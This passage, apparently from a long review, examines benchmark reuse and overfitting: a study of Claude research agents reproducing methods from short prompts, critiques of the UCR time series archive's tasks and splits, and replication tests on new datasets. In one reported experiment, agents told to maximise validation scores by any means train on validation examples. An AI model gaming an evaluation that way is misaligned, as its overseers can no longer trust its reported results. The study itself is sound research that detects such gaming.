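On its own, this bound is weak. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 test items, the margin is about 20 points at 95% confidence. Thirty-two tokens can in principle carry about 530 bits, enough to record which of 500 random labellings an attacker should reverse. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, while real descriptions are written in a much smaller stock of technical shorthand. So the explanation depends on what people and AI agents write in those tokens.

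### A test with research agents

Bertran and colleagues tested the idea on AI research agents, which have an advantage over human researchers as subjects because an experimenter can start a new agent that has no information about the previous one's results. All the agents were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus. They worked on eight datasets for census income, synthetic gene data, text sentiment, CIFAR-10, ImageNet, image generation, human preferences between chatbot answers, and language modelling.

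An agent called the explorer repeatedly changed a training program and received a score on a validation set, which served as the reused benchmark. No agent could access a separate holdout set. The explorer ran for up to several hundred rounds, and its validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets. Two of the tasks, census income and sentiment, have only two classes, so a large number of classes cannot explain why their scores stayed close.

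Whenever the explorer set a new best score, a second agent compressed its method into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, the reproducer, then received that prompt and the training data, but not the explorer's code or the validation set. The reproducer came within a relative 5% of the explorer's validation result in 38 of 41 cases. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The prompts carried useful information. When Bertran and colleagues gave reproducers an empty prompt on six datasets, they only matched the explorer's first attempt. In a separate language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-default choices, and its method still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8. However, with the 5% tolerance, a reproducer could fall more than four points short of an explorer with 94% accuracy and still pass, so this test alone would not reveal a few points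 of adaptive overfitting.

In a second experiment, explorers received only one bit after each submission, indicating whether the model had beaten the best so far. They matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of explorers that saw full scores on all eight datasets. This also fits the Ladder explanation, since it shows that agents can make the same progress without exact scores, but it doesn't show that human researchers ignore the exact scores they see.

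One-bit feedback also gives a much tighter guarantee. Bertran and colleagues set limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements in advance. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the number of possible histories leading to the j-th improvement is at most the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining 49 submissions. For the seventh improvement, that is about 14 million. With 5,000 validation items and 95% confidence across all seven, the margin is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the last.

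A sharper calculation for accuracy gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification datasets, depending on the dataset and the stage of the run. The actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 1.9 points. Some of the later intervals did not overlap the earlier ones, which shows that the agents had made real progress.

Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the explanation fail. They gave explorers the individual validation examples and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels, which rewards memorisation. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. Reproducers with 128-token prompts fell more than 5% short of the explorer at all 38, and at 6 of the other 64. Treating such a shortfall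 as a sign of overfitting therefore gave a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

This result is less informative than it looks because the explorers overfitted mainly by training on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than adaptive reuse. The reproducers had no validation examples to train on, so they would have lost that advantage however long their prompts were. The experiment shows that the method detects blatant exploitation, but not whether it would detect the slow accumulation of lucky gains that the adaptive theory describes.

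The experiment also doesn't measure how much the field as a whole has overfitted. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Bertran and colleagues made the validation set and the holdout by splitting the standard evaluation data in half. If researchers had already spent years tuning methods to those images, scores on both halves would be inflated, and no gap would appear between them. Claude's background knowledge also probably includes many methods that researchers chose for their results on these benchmarks, but Arora and Zhang's referee is supposed to lack such knowledge. Bertran and colleagues recommend repeating the work on data collected after the model's training ended.

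Their results fit the description-length explanation well, but show only that these agents, over a few hundred rounds, found good methods without much overfitting and needed little information from the validation set.

The guarantees behind all four explanations are also weaker for smaller test sets. With the same limits of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the basic one-bit margin would grow from 1.8 points at the first improvement to 3.7 at the seventh on StarLightCurves, a UCR dataset with 8,236 test items. On Beef, which has 30 test items, it would grow from 31 points to 61.

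## The case that the archive itself is the problem

The argument over reuse is about whether a test score matches population accuracy. Some critics of the UCR archive worry instead that a score could match it exactly and still be a poor guide to any problem that people need to solve. Swelam and colleagues made the most detailed case for this view by tracing each of the archive's 128 datasets back to the study that produced the data.

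### Fifty-two pigs

Three of the datasets come from an experiment on whether vital signs can reveal a haemorrhage. Researchers recorded the vital signs of 52 pigs before and during induced bleeding. When Dau and colleagues added the data to the archive, they labelled each series with the pig it came from, so the task became identifying the pig.

The training set contains two stretches of 2,000 measurements from each pig, one from before the injury and one from after it. The test set contains the next two stretches of each recording, 208 in total. Each class therefore includes both healthy and injured states, and a good classifier has to ignore the change the experiment was about. It may also succeed by recognising the recording rather than the animal, because the training and test sets come from the same recordings.

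Tasks like this can decide which method looks better. *Back to Basics* (Dhariyal, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) tested two related methods, Rocket and MiniRocket, which pass each series through many small filters and fit a linear classifier to the results. On the pigs' airway pressure, MiniRocket scored 88% and Rocket 9%. When their published scores are averaged over all 109 datasets, MiniRocket leads by about 0.6 percentage points. Without the airway dataset, Rocket would lead by about 0.2 points. Researchers often compare average ranks instead, which limits the effect of one extreme result but still counts the three pig datasets separately, even though they come from the same 52 animals.

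### The provenance audit

Swelam and colleagues examined the source study, labels and train/test split of every dataset. AI agents drafted each record from the original publications and had to quote the passage behind every decisive claim. Other agents checked the quotations and rederived the verdicts. The researchers then settled every verdict on which the agents disagreed or had low confidence. Errors the agents shared could have survived, but the records are public, so others can check them.

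The audit found that 52 of the 128 datasets have artificially constructed tasks, meaning that the source study posed no real classification problem or that the archive's labels answer a different question. The reasons are as follows, with five datasets counted twice:

- **A recording detail became the label (13 datasets).** In *ItalyPowerDemand*, the classifier has to tell whether a day's electricity demand comes from the colder or the warmer half of the year.
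- **The source of the recording became the label (14).** The pig datasets belong here, as does *CinCECGTorso*. Its data come from a competition on locating heart damage, but the archive's task is to tell four people apart.
- **The archive replaced or invented the target (13).** In *HouseTwenty*, the classifier has to distinguish a whole house's electricity use from that of two appliances.
- **The original task was a toy (17).** For *GunPoint*, the archive's curators filmed two actors either drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger.

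The remaining 76 datasets have real tasks, but only 38 of them contain sequences in time. The others contain other kinds of sequences, such as light intensity at successive wavelengths or the outline of a leaf.

| What orders the values | Real task | Constructed task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 38 | 33 | 71 |
| Wavelength, position on an outline, etc. | 38 | 11 | 49 |
| A computer simulation | 0 | 8 | 8 |
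| All datasets | 76 | 52 | 128 |

The figure of 52 depends on a strict definition of a real task. A simulated dataset can be a sensible way to check whether an algorithm finds a known pattern, and Swelam and colleagues acknowledge that a derived label doesn't by itself make a task invalid. Their count is generous in other respects, because they classify four datasets with undocumented origins as real tasks and don't consider the lack of a time axis a fault.

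### Test sets that are not independent

In 41 datasets, the test set is not independent of the training set. For another 65, Swelam and colleagues couldn't find the information needed to check, so 41 is a minimum.

Seventeen of the 41 datasets contain test series that are exact copies of training series. This is contamination, since a model can get these items right by memory. The share is largest in *PowerCons*, a dataset of household electricity use, where 67 of the 180 test items (37%) are copies. In *Crop*, a dataset of satellite measurements of farmland, the share is 16%.

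The share of copies in a dataset is a poor guide to how much they change the score. On *PowerCons*, MiniRocket scored 100% on the copies and 99.1% on everything else, so the copies added only about 0.3 points to its overall score. On *Crop*, it scored 99.2% on the copies and 72.2% on the rest, so they added about 4.4 points. In *ElectricDevices*, copies lower the score because some identical series have conflicting labels. Applying the same calculation to all 17 datasets and averaging over the archive gives an inflation of only about 0.1 points. Even that may be too high, since the copied items could be easier than the others anyway.

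In the other 24 datasets, the training and test sets share a source they should not. Which sources they may share depends on the task. A system that recognises hand movements should be tested on new people, while a system that identifies people should be tested on new recordings of the people it was trained on. The *ECG200* dataset contains 200 heartbeats, all from one recording of one patient, so a high score on it is no evidence that a method works on other patients. In *Wafer*, a semiconductor manufacturing dataset, the archive treats six sensor traces of the same silicon wafer as separate items, and every trace in the training set has at least one other from the same wafer in the test set.

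Dau and colleagues made two datasets from one study in which four people performed gestures while wearing a smartwatch. In *GesturePebbleZ1*, all four people appear in both the training and test sets, while in *GesturePebbleZ2* the test set contains only people who are not in the training set. The researchers expected the second version to be harder, and their baseline results confirmed it. However, for most of the datasets whose training and test sets share sources, nobody has measured how many points the sharing adds.

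### Tasks that do not need time order

Time series classification is a separate field because the order of the measurements is supposed to matter. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) tested this by rearranging the measurements in the same way for every series in a dataset. If the fortieth measurement moved to seventh place in one series, it did so in all of them. This destroys trends and local shapes but keeps each measurement in the same position across series. According to Swelam and colleagues, accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 datasets.

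A likely reason is that someone cut out and aligned the series in advance. If every heartbeat in a dataset peaks at the fortieth measurement, a classifier can treat that measurement like a column in a spreadsheet. A system monitoring a live signal can't do this until it finds where each heartbeat begins. The result shows only that classifiers can do about as well without using the order of the measurements, which may still carry information in these datasets.

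Dhariyal and colleagues studied the same question using ordinary tabular classifiers, which treat each measurement as a separate column and ignore the order. On each of 109 datasets, they compared the best of four tabular classifiers with the best of three Rocket variants. The best tabular classifier won or tied on 19% of the datasets and was less than 10 points behind on another 31%. They picked the best by test score, which slightly favours the tabular methods because there were more of them. Still, some of the tabular wins are far too large to be luck. On *EthanolLevel*, where the task is to judge alcohol content from the spectra of bottled spirits, a simple linear method scored 91% and the best Rocket variant scored 62%.

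Time series methods were still much more accurate on average. The best Rocket variant averaged 86% and the best tabular method 74%. On the pig datasets, no tabular classifier scored above 21%, while MiniRocket scored at least 88% on all three. The pig task is artificial, but it tests whether a method can find patterns that occur at different points in a series. Dropping every artificial task would remove some of the archive's better tests of that ability.

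In *Never a Dull Moment*, Henderson, Bryant and Fulcher (2023) used even less information, reducing each series to its mean and standard deviation. A linear classifier using only these two numbers beat chance on 69 of the 128 datasets. Adding 22 features that describe patterns in the series raised accuracy by an average of 33.7 points, so most of the archive needs more than the mean and spread. But on 45 of the 124 datasets where they could make the comparison, the extra features made no statistically significant difference.

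The two-number classifier got a perfect score on *GunPointOldVersusYoung*. Henderson and colleagues suggest this is because the young actor was shorter and had a shorter arm than the old one. But according to Dau and colleagues, the same two people appear in both classes, filmed in 2003 and again in 2018. A difference in the camera or its position is a more likely explanation, in which case the perfect score would not show that the classifier can distinguish people by age.

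### Which methods the archive favours

These faults would matter less if they affected all methods equally. Zhang and colleagues built a modified version of the archive, UCR Augmented, to test how well classifiers use time order. When they ran methods from seven categories on it, the rankings changed notably, with some previously overlooked methods doing well and other methods dropping.

The size of the datasets also affects the ranking. Gay and Lemaire (2019), in *Should we Reload Time Series Classification Performance Evaluation?*, describe a robot dataset with 20 training items and 601 test items, in which one class makes up 30% of the training set and 57% of the test set. They compared 11 published methods on the 85 datasets then in the archive. COTE had the best average rank overall, at 3.4, while SNB, an improved form of a classic statistical classifier, averaged 6.4. On the ten datasets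 with at least 1,000 training items, SNB averaged 3.4 and COTE 4.1. Ten datasets are too few to show that SNB is better on larger training sets, but its much worse overall rank clearly depends on the small ones.

Dempster, Foumani and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONSTER* that small datasets have shaped the whole field. In the standard collection of datasets that track a single measurement over time, they put the median training set at 217 examples. Training sets this small favor methods whose predictions change little from one sample to another, even if those methods would learn less from abundant data. They consider overfitting to the benchmark a less immediate concern because researchers have recently added new datasets. The datasets in their own collection each contain between about 10,000 and 59 million series.

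### The archivists' reply

Dau and colleagues had responded to many of these criticisms in 2018, when they released the current version of the archive. They answered "mea culpa" to the complaint that the data's origins were poorly documented, explaining that the archive began as a small project for Keogh's laboratory and that they hadn't expected it to become so important. They also called the complaint about unrealistic problems "somewhat warranted". The collection leans towards Keogh's interests, such as insects and arrowheads, and towards data that were easy to make with a scanner or camera. They accepted every donated dataset, but offers were rare.

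They defended rescaling each series to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Without it, a classifier could exploit the absolute height of an actor's hand in *GunPoint* and then fail when someone moved the camera or an actor wore higher heels. This is a good argument, but the archive doesn't rescale its series consistently. If it did, the classifier that Henderson and colleagues built from the mean and standard deviation could not have distinguished the classes.

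Dau and colleagues kept the single train/test split so that results could be reproduced exactly, but they regard it as a minimum check. For most datasets, they recommend also pooling the data and averaging over many random splits. One researcher's results differed from theirs by as much as 6 points on some datasets because one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other had eight. Repeated splits reduce this kind of noise, but they can also mix sources that should stay apart. Dau and colleagues make an exception for *EthanolLevel*, where no type of bottle appears in both the training and test sets. The same caution applies to *GesturePebbleZ2*, since random splits would put the same people in both sets.

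Dau and colleagues complain that many papers may misattribute the gains they report on the archive. Their example is wavelets, which describe a series at several levels of detail. On an artificial dataset called *CBF*, the simplest baseline had an error rate of 14.8%, and a wavelet method cut this to 5%. Replacing short stretches of each series with their averages also gave 5%, and ordinary smoothing gave 5.5%, so the multiple levels of detail had contributed nothing. Dau and colleagues suspect that a large fraction of several hundred papers have similar problems, but they did not count them. In such cases the gain in accuracy can be real even though the explanation is wrong, and researchers who believe the explanation may apply the method where it doesn't help.

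The two sides disagree less than the criticism suggests. Dau and colleagues described the pig datasets as challenging, with many classes and few training examples, and openly explained how they built them. Swelam and colleagues still consider the archive a reasonable tool for comparing algorithms, but they reject treating archive-wide scores as evidence of performance on real problems. They did not re-rank methods on the 38 real temporal tasks, so their audit doesn't show whether the best methods on the full archive are also the best on those tasks.

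### Why new data alone is not enough

Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016), in *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, called new data "the only real route to detecting genuine improvement". That is sound advice against adaptive overfitting, but it doesn't fix a badly chosen task. As before, A(S) is a model's test score and A(D) its population accuracy. If A(R) is its accuracy on the problem that matters in practice, then

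A(S) − A(R) = (A(S) − A(D)) + (A(D) − A(R))

A larger test set, fewer evaluations or a fresh sample from the same source can shrink A(S) − A(D), which reflects luck and adaptive overfitting. None of them changes A(D) − A(R), the difference between performance on the benchmark task and on the real one.

Suppose a laboratory repeated the pig experiment with 52 new animals and built the datasets the same way. If MiniRocket again identified nearly every pig, a replication study would correctly report no sign of adaptive overfitting. But the result would not show whether the method can detect bleeding, because the classifier was trained to identify individual pigs. Similarly, a faithful replication of *ECG200* would draw more heartbeats from the same patient.

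New collections can also add new constructed tasks. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) expanded a sister archive, for data with several simultaneous measurements, from 30 to 133 datasets. In some of these, experts had scored rehabilitation exercises from 0 to 100, and the classification task uses only two classes, good and bad, split at 50. The paper also turned 15 problems of predicting a number into classification tasks by dividing the range into classes, using practically meaningful cut-offs where possible.

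The remedy for a flawed task is to start from a prediction that someone needs, decide what counts as a new case, and split the data accordingly. Dempster and colleagues do this kind of splitting for some datasets, for example by keeping all of a speaker's recordings on one side. For the pigs, the remedy would mean restoring the bleeding label and testing on animals absent from training. The scores would then be less precise, because holding out 12 pigs would leave only 72 stretches of recording in the test set, and stretches from the same animal are not independent. If each pig counted as one item, the standard error at 80% accuracy would be about 12 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 208 independent items. The repaired test would measure something useful, but picking the best of many methods on it would inflate the winner's score far more than on the original test.

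## Does progress in time series classification hold on new datasets?

Flawed tasks and leaked splits limit what a score on the UCR archive can mean, but newer methods may still be better classifiers than older ones. One way to test this is to run both on datasets that had little or no part in developing them. In the largest such test, on 30 datasets, most of the improvement over an old baseline remained, but the archive's top method was no longer ahead of its closest competitor.

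### The baseline and the first large comparison

The field's standard baseline is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each test series the label of the most similar training series. The simplest measure of similarity compares two series position by position and adds up the squared differences. It works badly when the same shape comes slightly earlier in one series than in the other. For example, the series (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) each contain one spike, but they differ by 1 at two positions, so the sum is 2.

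Dynamic time warping (DTW) solves this by letting one position match several neighbouring positions in the other series. It starts with a grid in which cell (i, j) holds the squared difference between the i-th value of series a and the j-th value of series b. It then looks for the cheapest path from the first cell to the last, moving forward by at most one position in each series at every step. The lowest cost of reaching a cell depends only on the cells just before it:

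D(i, j) = (aᵢ − bⱼ)² + min{D(i − 1, j), D(i, j − 1), D(i − 1, j − 1)}

For the two spikes, the path (1,1), (2,1), (3,2), (4,3), (4,4) matches spike with spike, and the values in every matched pair are equal, so the DTW distance is 0. Researchers often add a warping window, which limits how far apart two matched positions can be, and tune it on the training data.

DTW was hard to beat for years. *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off* cites two 2008 studies that tested eight distance measures on 38 datasets and found none significantly better than DTW. The bake-off tested 18 recently published algorithms on the 85 datasets then in the archive, averaging each result over 100 random train/test splits. Only nine were significantly more accurate than both baselines, nearest-neighbour DTW and Rotation Forest, a general-purpose classifier. The winner, COTE, was over 8% more accurate on average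 than either baseline. Some of the researchers running the comparison had invented COTE, and they called the findings "a little embarrassing".

Some earlier gains had also depended on a faulty baseline. On the *Coffee* dataset, most papers reported a 17.9% error rate for DTW, which nearly any new method could beat. That figure came from data that had not been rescaled, and DTW makes no errors on the rescaled data.

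### Forty methods on 112 datasets

Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023), in *Bake off redux*, repeated the exercise with 40 methods on the 112 UCR datasets whose series are complete and of equal length. They used 30 random splits of each dataset, grouped the methods into eight families and selected the best of each family for further comparison. If a method's designers chose it because it did well on these datasets, random splits can't remove any advantage that gave it.

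HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiRocket-Hydra performed best. HIVE-COTE 2, a descendant of COTE, combines the votes of four different kinds of classifier. MultiRocket-Hydra belongs to the same filter-based family as Rocket and MiniRocket.

Comparisons like this usually report average ranks. On each dataset, the most accurate method gets rank 1 and the next gets rank 2. Tied methods share the average of the ranks they occupy. The average rank ignores the size of each win and depends on which other methods are included. For example, WEASEL 2.0 beat QUANT on 57 datasets and lost on 51, yet its average rank was slightly worse because of how the two did against the other six methods.

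HIVE-COTE 2 had the best average rank, averaged 89.1% accuracy, and was significantly more accurate than six of the other seven finalists. It led MultiRocket-Hydra by only 0.7 percentage points, with 59 wins, 46 losses and 7 ties. Middlehurst and his co-authors conclude that HIVE-COTE 2 performs significantly better on the archive, but their pairwise test of these two methods gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

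### Thirty further datasets

HIVE-COTE had been in development for over five years, and its designers had judged every advance on these same datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues therefore collected 30 more to check for overfitting. Not all were equally fresh:

- **Fifteen were already in the UCR archive**, but outside the 112. Eleven had series of unequal length, which the researchers padded with the series average plus slight noise. Four had missing values, so they dropped the affected series.
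- **Four were regression problems**, where the original task was to predict a number. The researchers divided the numbers into classes by hand.
- **Eleven were completely new to the archive.** They included temperature readings from a 3D printer, the brightness of stars and the vibrations of a car on different road surfaces.

The table shows the results. The average ranks are calculated from the published counts of wins, ties and losses between each pair of finalists, so they leave out the DTW baseline.

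| Method | Accuracy on the 112 | Accuracy on the 30 | Average rank on the 112 | Average rank on the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE 2 | 89.1% | 81.8% | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| MultiRocket-Hydra | 88.4% | 82.4% | 3.27 | 3.40 |
| RDST | 87.6% | 81.2% | 4.42 | 4.08 |
| H-InceptionTime | 87.6% | 78.3% | 4.31 | 5.13 |
| WEASEL 2.0 | 87.4% | 79.6% | 4.65 | 5.27 |
| QUANT | 86.7% | 81.0% | 4.63 | 4.17 |
| FreshPRINCE | 85.5% | 81.3% | 5.66 | 4.57 |
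| Proximity Forest | 83.7% | 79.5% | 6.19 | 5.57 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | 75.6% | 69.9% | – | – |

Every method scored lower on the 30 new datasets, which could be due to overfitting to the archive or to harder problems. The baseline, DTW, helps separate these explanations because it is older than the archive and nobody designed it to do well there. Its score fell by 5.7 points, compared with 6.0 for MultiRocket-Hydra and 7.3 for HIVE-COTE 2, so harder data probably explains most of the drop for those two methods.

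Most of the gains over the DTW baseline remained on the further datasets. MultiRocket-Hydra led DTW by 12.8 points on the archive and by 12.6 on the further datasets. HIVE-COTE 2's lead shrank from 13.5 points to 11.9, but it beat DTW on 26 of the 30 datasets. On the eleven completely new datasets, its lead averaged 13.0 points. Two road-surface datasets with padded series raised that average, which was 9.8 points on the other nine.

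The order of the methods changed more. The correlation between the eight finalists' orders on the two collections is 0.79 by average rank and 0.55 by average accuracy, where 1 would mean an identical order. The top two swapped places, and Proximity Forest kept the worst average rank. FreshPRINCE rose from seventh to third in accuracy, although only 0.3 points separated it from QUANT in fifth place.

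H-InceptionTime, a neural network, fell from fourth to last in accuracy. It was the most accurate of the eight methods on three hand-gesture datasets. But on *PLAID*, which records the electricity use of appliances, it scored about 48%, while the other seven scored between 88% and 94%. In a collection of 30 datasets, a few failures like this can move a method several places in the ranking.

### Why HIVE-COTE 2 lost its lead

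Middlehurst and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the gap between the top two methods was less clear on the further datasets: the smaller number of datasets, the kind of data they contain, or a bias in the algorithms' design. The published accuracies for each dataset let us examine all three. Three of HIVE-COTE 2's results seem to be listed beside the wrong datasets in the published table. The calculations here move them to the datasets they appear to belong to, which reproduces the reported 14 wins and 16 losses against MultiRocket-Hydra.

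The small number of datasets explains why the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the two methods has a standard deviation of 3.6 points across datasets, so its average over 30 datasets has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Even if HIVE-COTE 2's 0.7-point lead on the archive were real, a test on 30 datasets would usually fail to detect it. Chance explains the reversal less well, because going from 0.7 points ahead on the archive to 0.7 points behind on the new datasets is a change of about two standard errors.

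Three closely related datasets produced the whole reversal. They are converted regression problems from simulated flood modelling, and MultiRocket-Hydra won on them by 6.3, 4.2 and 10.9 points. On the other 27 datasets, the two methods' average accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other, and on the eleven completely new ones HIVE-COTE 2 was 0.3 points ahead. Dropping datasets after seeing the results is a bad way to pick a winner, but it shows how much the reversal depends on a single source. The 30 datasets come from at most 18 sources, so the standard error understates the true uncertainty.

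Bias in design is the hardest explanation to test. HIVE-COTE 2's designers had used the archive for years, but every method in the comparison had relied on results from it. If both leading methods had overfitted by the same amount, the gap between them would not show it. Comparing each method with DTW is more informative. On the new datasets, HIVE-COTE 2's gain over DTW shrank by 1.6 points, while MultiRocket-Hydra's shrank by 0.2. A small bias in HIVE-COTE 2's design could explain this, but so could a sample of datasets that happened not to suit it.

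Overfitting could not have produced MultiRocket-Hydra's advantage in training speed. MultiRocket-Hydra trained on all 142 datasets in 1.3 hours, compared with 264 hours for HIVE-COTE 2.

The test covered only the best method in each family, so it can't show whether small improvements within a family hold on new datasets. On the archive, HIVE-COTE 2 was 1.2 points more accurate than the previous version, and H-InceptionTime was 0.2 points more accurate than InceptionTime. Researchers reported both improvements as statistically significant, but nobody checked either on the 30 further datasets.

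### The referee who called progress an illusion

Middlehurst and colleagues published the journal's reviews along with their replies. One anonymous referee found it implausible that dozens to hundreds of papers had each improved on the last, as they reported. Yet by the referee's estimate, 99% of researchers with a real classification problem still used simple nearest-neighbour methods. The referee suggested that progress might be "mostly an illusion caused by overfitting on UCR data", that the archive might be a bad proxy for real problems, or that the new methods might really be better but outsiders didn't know how to use them.

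The three researchers answered separately. Anthony Bagnall said the pattern of results was the same on the 30 further datasets, and that it is difficult to overfit such a large and varied collection without leakage: "You cannot memorise test instances if you do not see them." He also pointed out that nearly all the methods in the new comparison were significantly better than DTW, compared with only half in the first. He had not noticed the trend the referee described, and thought specialists tend to stay with the methods they know. Food scientists, for example, habitually smooth their spectra and apply one standard regression technique.

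Matthew Middlehurst agreed that the archive's data are cleaner than much real data, but denied that the progress was an illusion. He and Patrick Schäfer both thought better methods were too hard to find or use. Schäfer noted that one of the papers the referee cited had tested only nearest-neighbour DTW.

The referee was not persuaded and replied that researchers endlessly refine complicated methods while leaving the baseline alone. The referee said of specialists who keep using what they know, "Perhaps they stick to what works."

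Bagnall's argument about memorisation is too narrow, because the coin-flip attack described earlier uses scores to produce a large false gain without access to any test labels. His evidence from the further datasets is much stronger. The improvement over DTW should have shrunk sharply on those datasets if it had come mostly from overfitting, but it did not.

The referee's complaint about the baseline is harder to dismiss. According to Dau and colleagues, at least a dozen simple changes can improve DTW, including smoothing the data, tuning the warping window more carefully and using several neighbours instead of one. They say such changes in many cases close most or all of the gap between DTW and more complex distance measures. A 12-point lead over plain DTW can therefore hold on new data and still overstate how much the newer methods improve on a carefully tuned DTW.

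How often practitioners use a method is weak evidence either way, because they may avoid a better classifier that is slow or not included in their software. The referee named six papers in support of the 99% estimate, far too few to establish it.

The replies also describe a clear case of overfitting by one method, a neural network called LSTM-FCN that had reported strong results on the archive. Middlehurst and colleagues re-evaluated it and found that it ranked below ResNet, an older network. They say its designers had picked the best model by its test results and adjusted its size by hand for each dataset. The original code for another method, GRAIL, used the test series when learning how to represent the data. After Middlehurst and colleagues fixed this, GRAIL averaged 72.7% on the archive, below the DTW baseline. They think the fix may partly explain why it did worse than its published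 results, although they also used different datasets and splits.

### Choosing which datasets to report

Researchers can also exaggerate progress by leaving out the datasets on which their method does badly. Dau and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing an invented method called FQT, on 20 UCR datasets, with nearest-neighbour classification using ordinary position-by-position distance. FQT had the lower error rate on all 20, by an average of 2.7 points and by as much as 6.8. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets were a fair sample, the chance of FQT winning on all 20 would be about one in a million.

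First Quarter Truncation (FQT) throws away the first quarter of every series and then measures distance in the ordinary way. Dau and colleagues ran it on all 85 datasets then in the archive, counting a win only if the error rate fell by at least one point. FQT won on 19 and lost or drew on 66. On *MedicalImages*, its accuracy was 23 points lower. The 20 datasets in the flattering table were the 19 wins plus one improvement too small to count.

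Researchers can report only the datasets that favour their method without tuning on test data or misreporting a number. Resampling would not expose this, so a reader would need the results on the missing datasets to detect it. From roughly 2006 to 2011, the archivists asked people who wanted the data to promise informally that they would test on every dataset, but some used only a few. Dau and colleagues quote papers that used 22 or 48 datasets without explaining the choice, but stress that they can't tell whether anyone picked the favourable ones. There can be good reasons for using a subset. One group said it chose 17 datasets with few series because its algorithm was slow.

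Selective use of datasets is still common in the neighbouring field of multivariate classification, where each series records several measurements at once. For their 2026 paper on the Multiverse archive, Middlehurst and colleagues surveyed 155 papers that proposed new methods and tested them on the older archive of 30 multivariate datasets. On average, the papers used about 19 of the 30. Fewer than half clearly provided code, and 16 did not make their test procedure clear. In 25 papers, the algorithms compared outnumbered the datasets, which makes it easy to mistake chance differences for real ones.

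The survey also compares published results for six methods on the 25 datasets they shared. ConvTran, a more recent neural network, had the best average rank. HIVE-COTE 2, which the survey describes as a six-year-old algorithm, won on the most datasets, and the difference between the two was not significant. HIVE-COTE 2 also had the higher average accuracy, at 74.0% to ConvTran's 71.4%, although most of that gap comes from a single dataset on the alcohol content of whisky. After more than a hundred new methods, results on the archive did not show that one of the most prominent was better than HIVE-COTE 2. This doesn't prove that progress had stopped, because 30 datasets may be too few to detect it, as Middlehurst and colleagues suggest.

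Leaving some datasets out while designing a method is a partial safeguard. Angus Dempster, François Petitjean and Geoffrey Webb developed Rocket on a subset of the archive. The remaining datasets give a fairer test because their scores did not directly influence the design. The test is still not fully independent, because the whole archive was public and earlier papers had already shown which kinds of method did well on it. The 22 time series features in catch22, by contrast, were chosen from a library of more than 7,700 by their performance on the UCR datasets, so catch22's scores on those datasets are not an independent test.

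### The comparison that would settle it

The evidence so far is strongest that large gains hold up on new datasets. HIVE-COTE 2's lead over DTW was 1.6 points smaller on the further datasets than on the archive, but the lead has a standard deviation of 11.4 points across those datasets. If it varies about as much on the archive, the 1.6-point change has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the archive could overstate the lead by anywhere from nothing to about 6 points. Even a 6-point overstatement would leave more than half of the original 13.5-point lead.

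Scores and close rankings deserve less trust. HIVE-COTE 2's 89% accuracy on the archive doesn't mean a user can expect 89% on a new problem. There is also no good evidence about whether HIVE-COTE 2 or MultiRocket-Hydra is more accurate in general.

A better test would use the dates when datasets were added to the archives. Researchers would run each method with its published settings and compare its gain over DTW on datasets that were available to its designers with its gain on datasets added later. If adaptive reuse had inflated the gains, they should be smaller on the later datasets, and the drop should be larger for methods that were tuned for longer.

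The Multiverse archive makes this possible on a larger scale, because 103 of its 133 datasets were not in the original collection of 30. In its first benchmark, HIVE-COTE 2 ranked first on the 74 datasets that all the methods completed, though not significantly ahead of several others. The benchmark doesn't show whether progress holds on new datasets, because it combined old and new datasets in its rankings, covered only 17 methods from one software library, and ran each method once. A fair comparison would also have to match old and new datasets by type, since over three quarters of the full archive consists of movement or medical signals. Otherwise, a difference in the type of data could be mistaken for overfitting.

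If the spreads in the 30 further datasets are typical, about 50 new and unrelated datasets would be enough to estimate the gap between HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiRocket-Hydra with a standard error of half a point. Estimating HIVE-COTE 2's gain over DTW with the same precision would take about 500.

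## Do gains in computer vision carry over to newly collected test sets?

Testing time series methods on new datasets also changed the problems, so any change in scores was hard to interpret. Image classification allows a closer check, because researchers can collect new pictures for the same classes and run published models on them unchanged. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers ran such checks on three image benchmarks and one text benchmark. Scores usually fell, sometimes by a lot, but nearly all of the improvement from older models to newer ones remained.

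### Building the new test sets

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) began with CIFAR-10. Its creators had paid students to pick images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns, and many suitable thumbnails were left over. The researchers traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and kept the 25 most common nouns in each class, which cover more than 95% of the dataset. Matching the nouns mattered because the classes are odder than their names suggest. For example, "stealth bomber" is the most common noun in the airplane class.

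One researcher then took the students' role in picking about 9,000 candidate images, and another reviewed them. They drew about 2,000 of the images that passed, in the same proportions as the original nouns, and removed near-duplicates of old images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished.

For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues returned to the photo site Flickr and used pictures from a similar period. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained images from ImageNet's validation set, which most papers had used as their test set, so the researchers could choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old images. The new test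 set, ImageNet-V2, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

### Lower scores in nearly the same order

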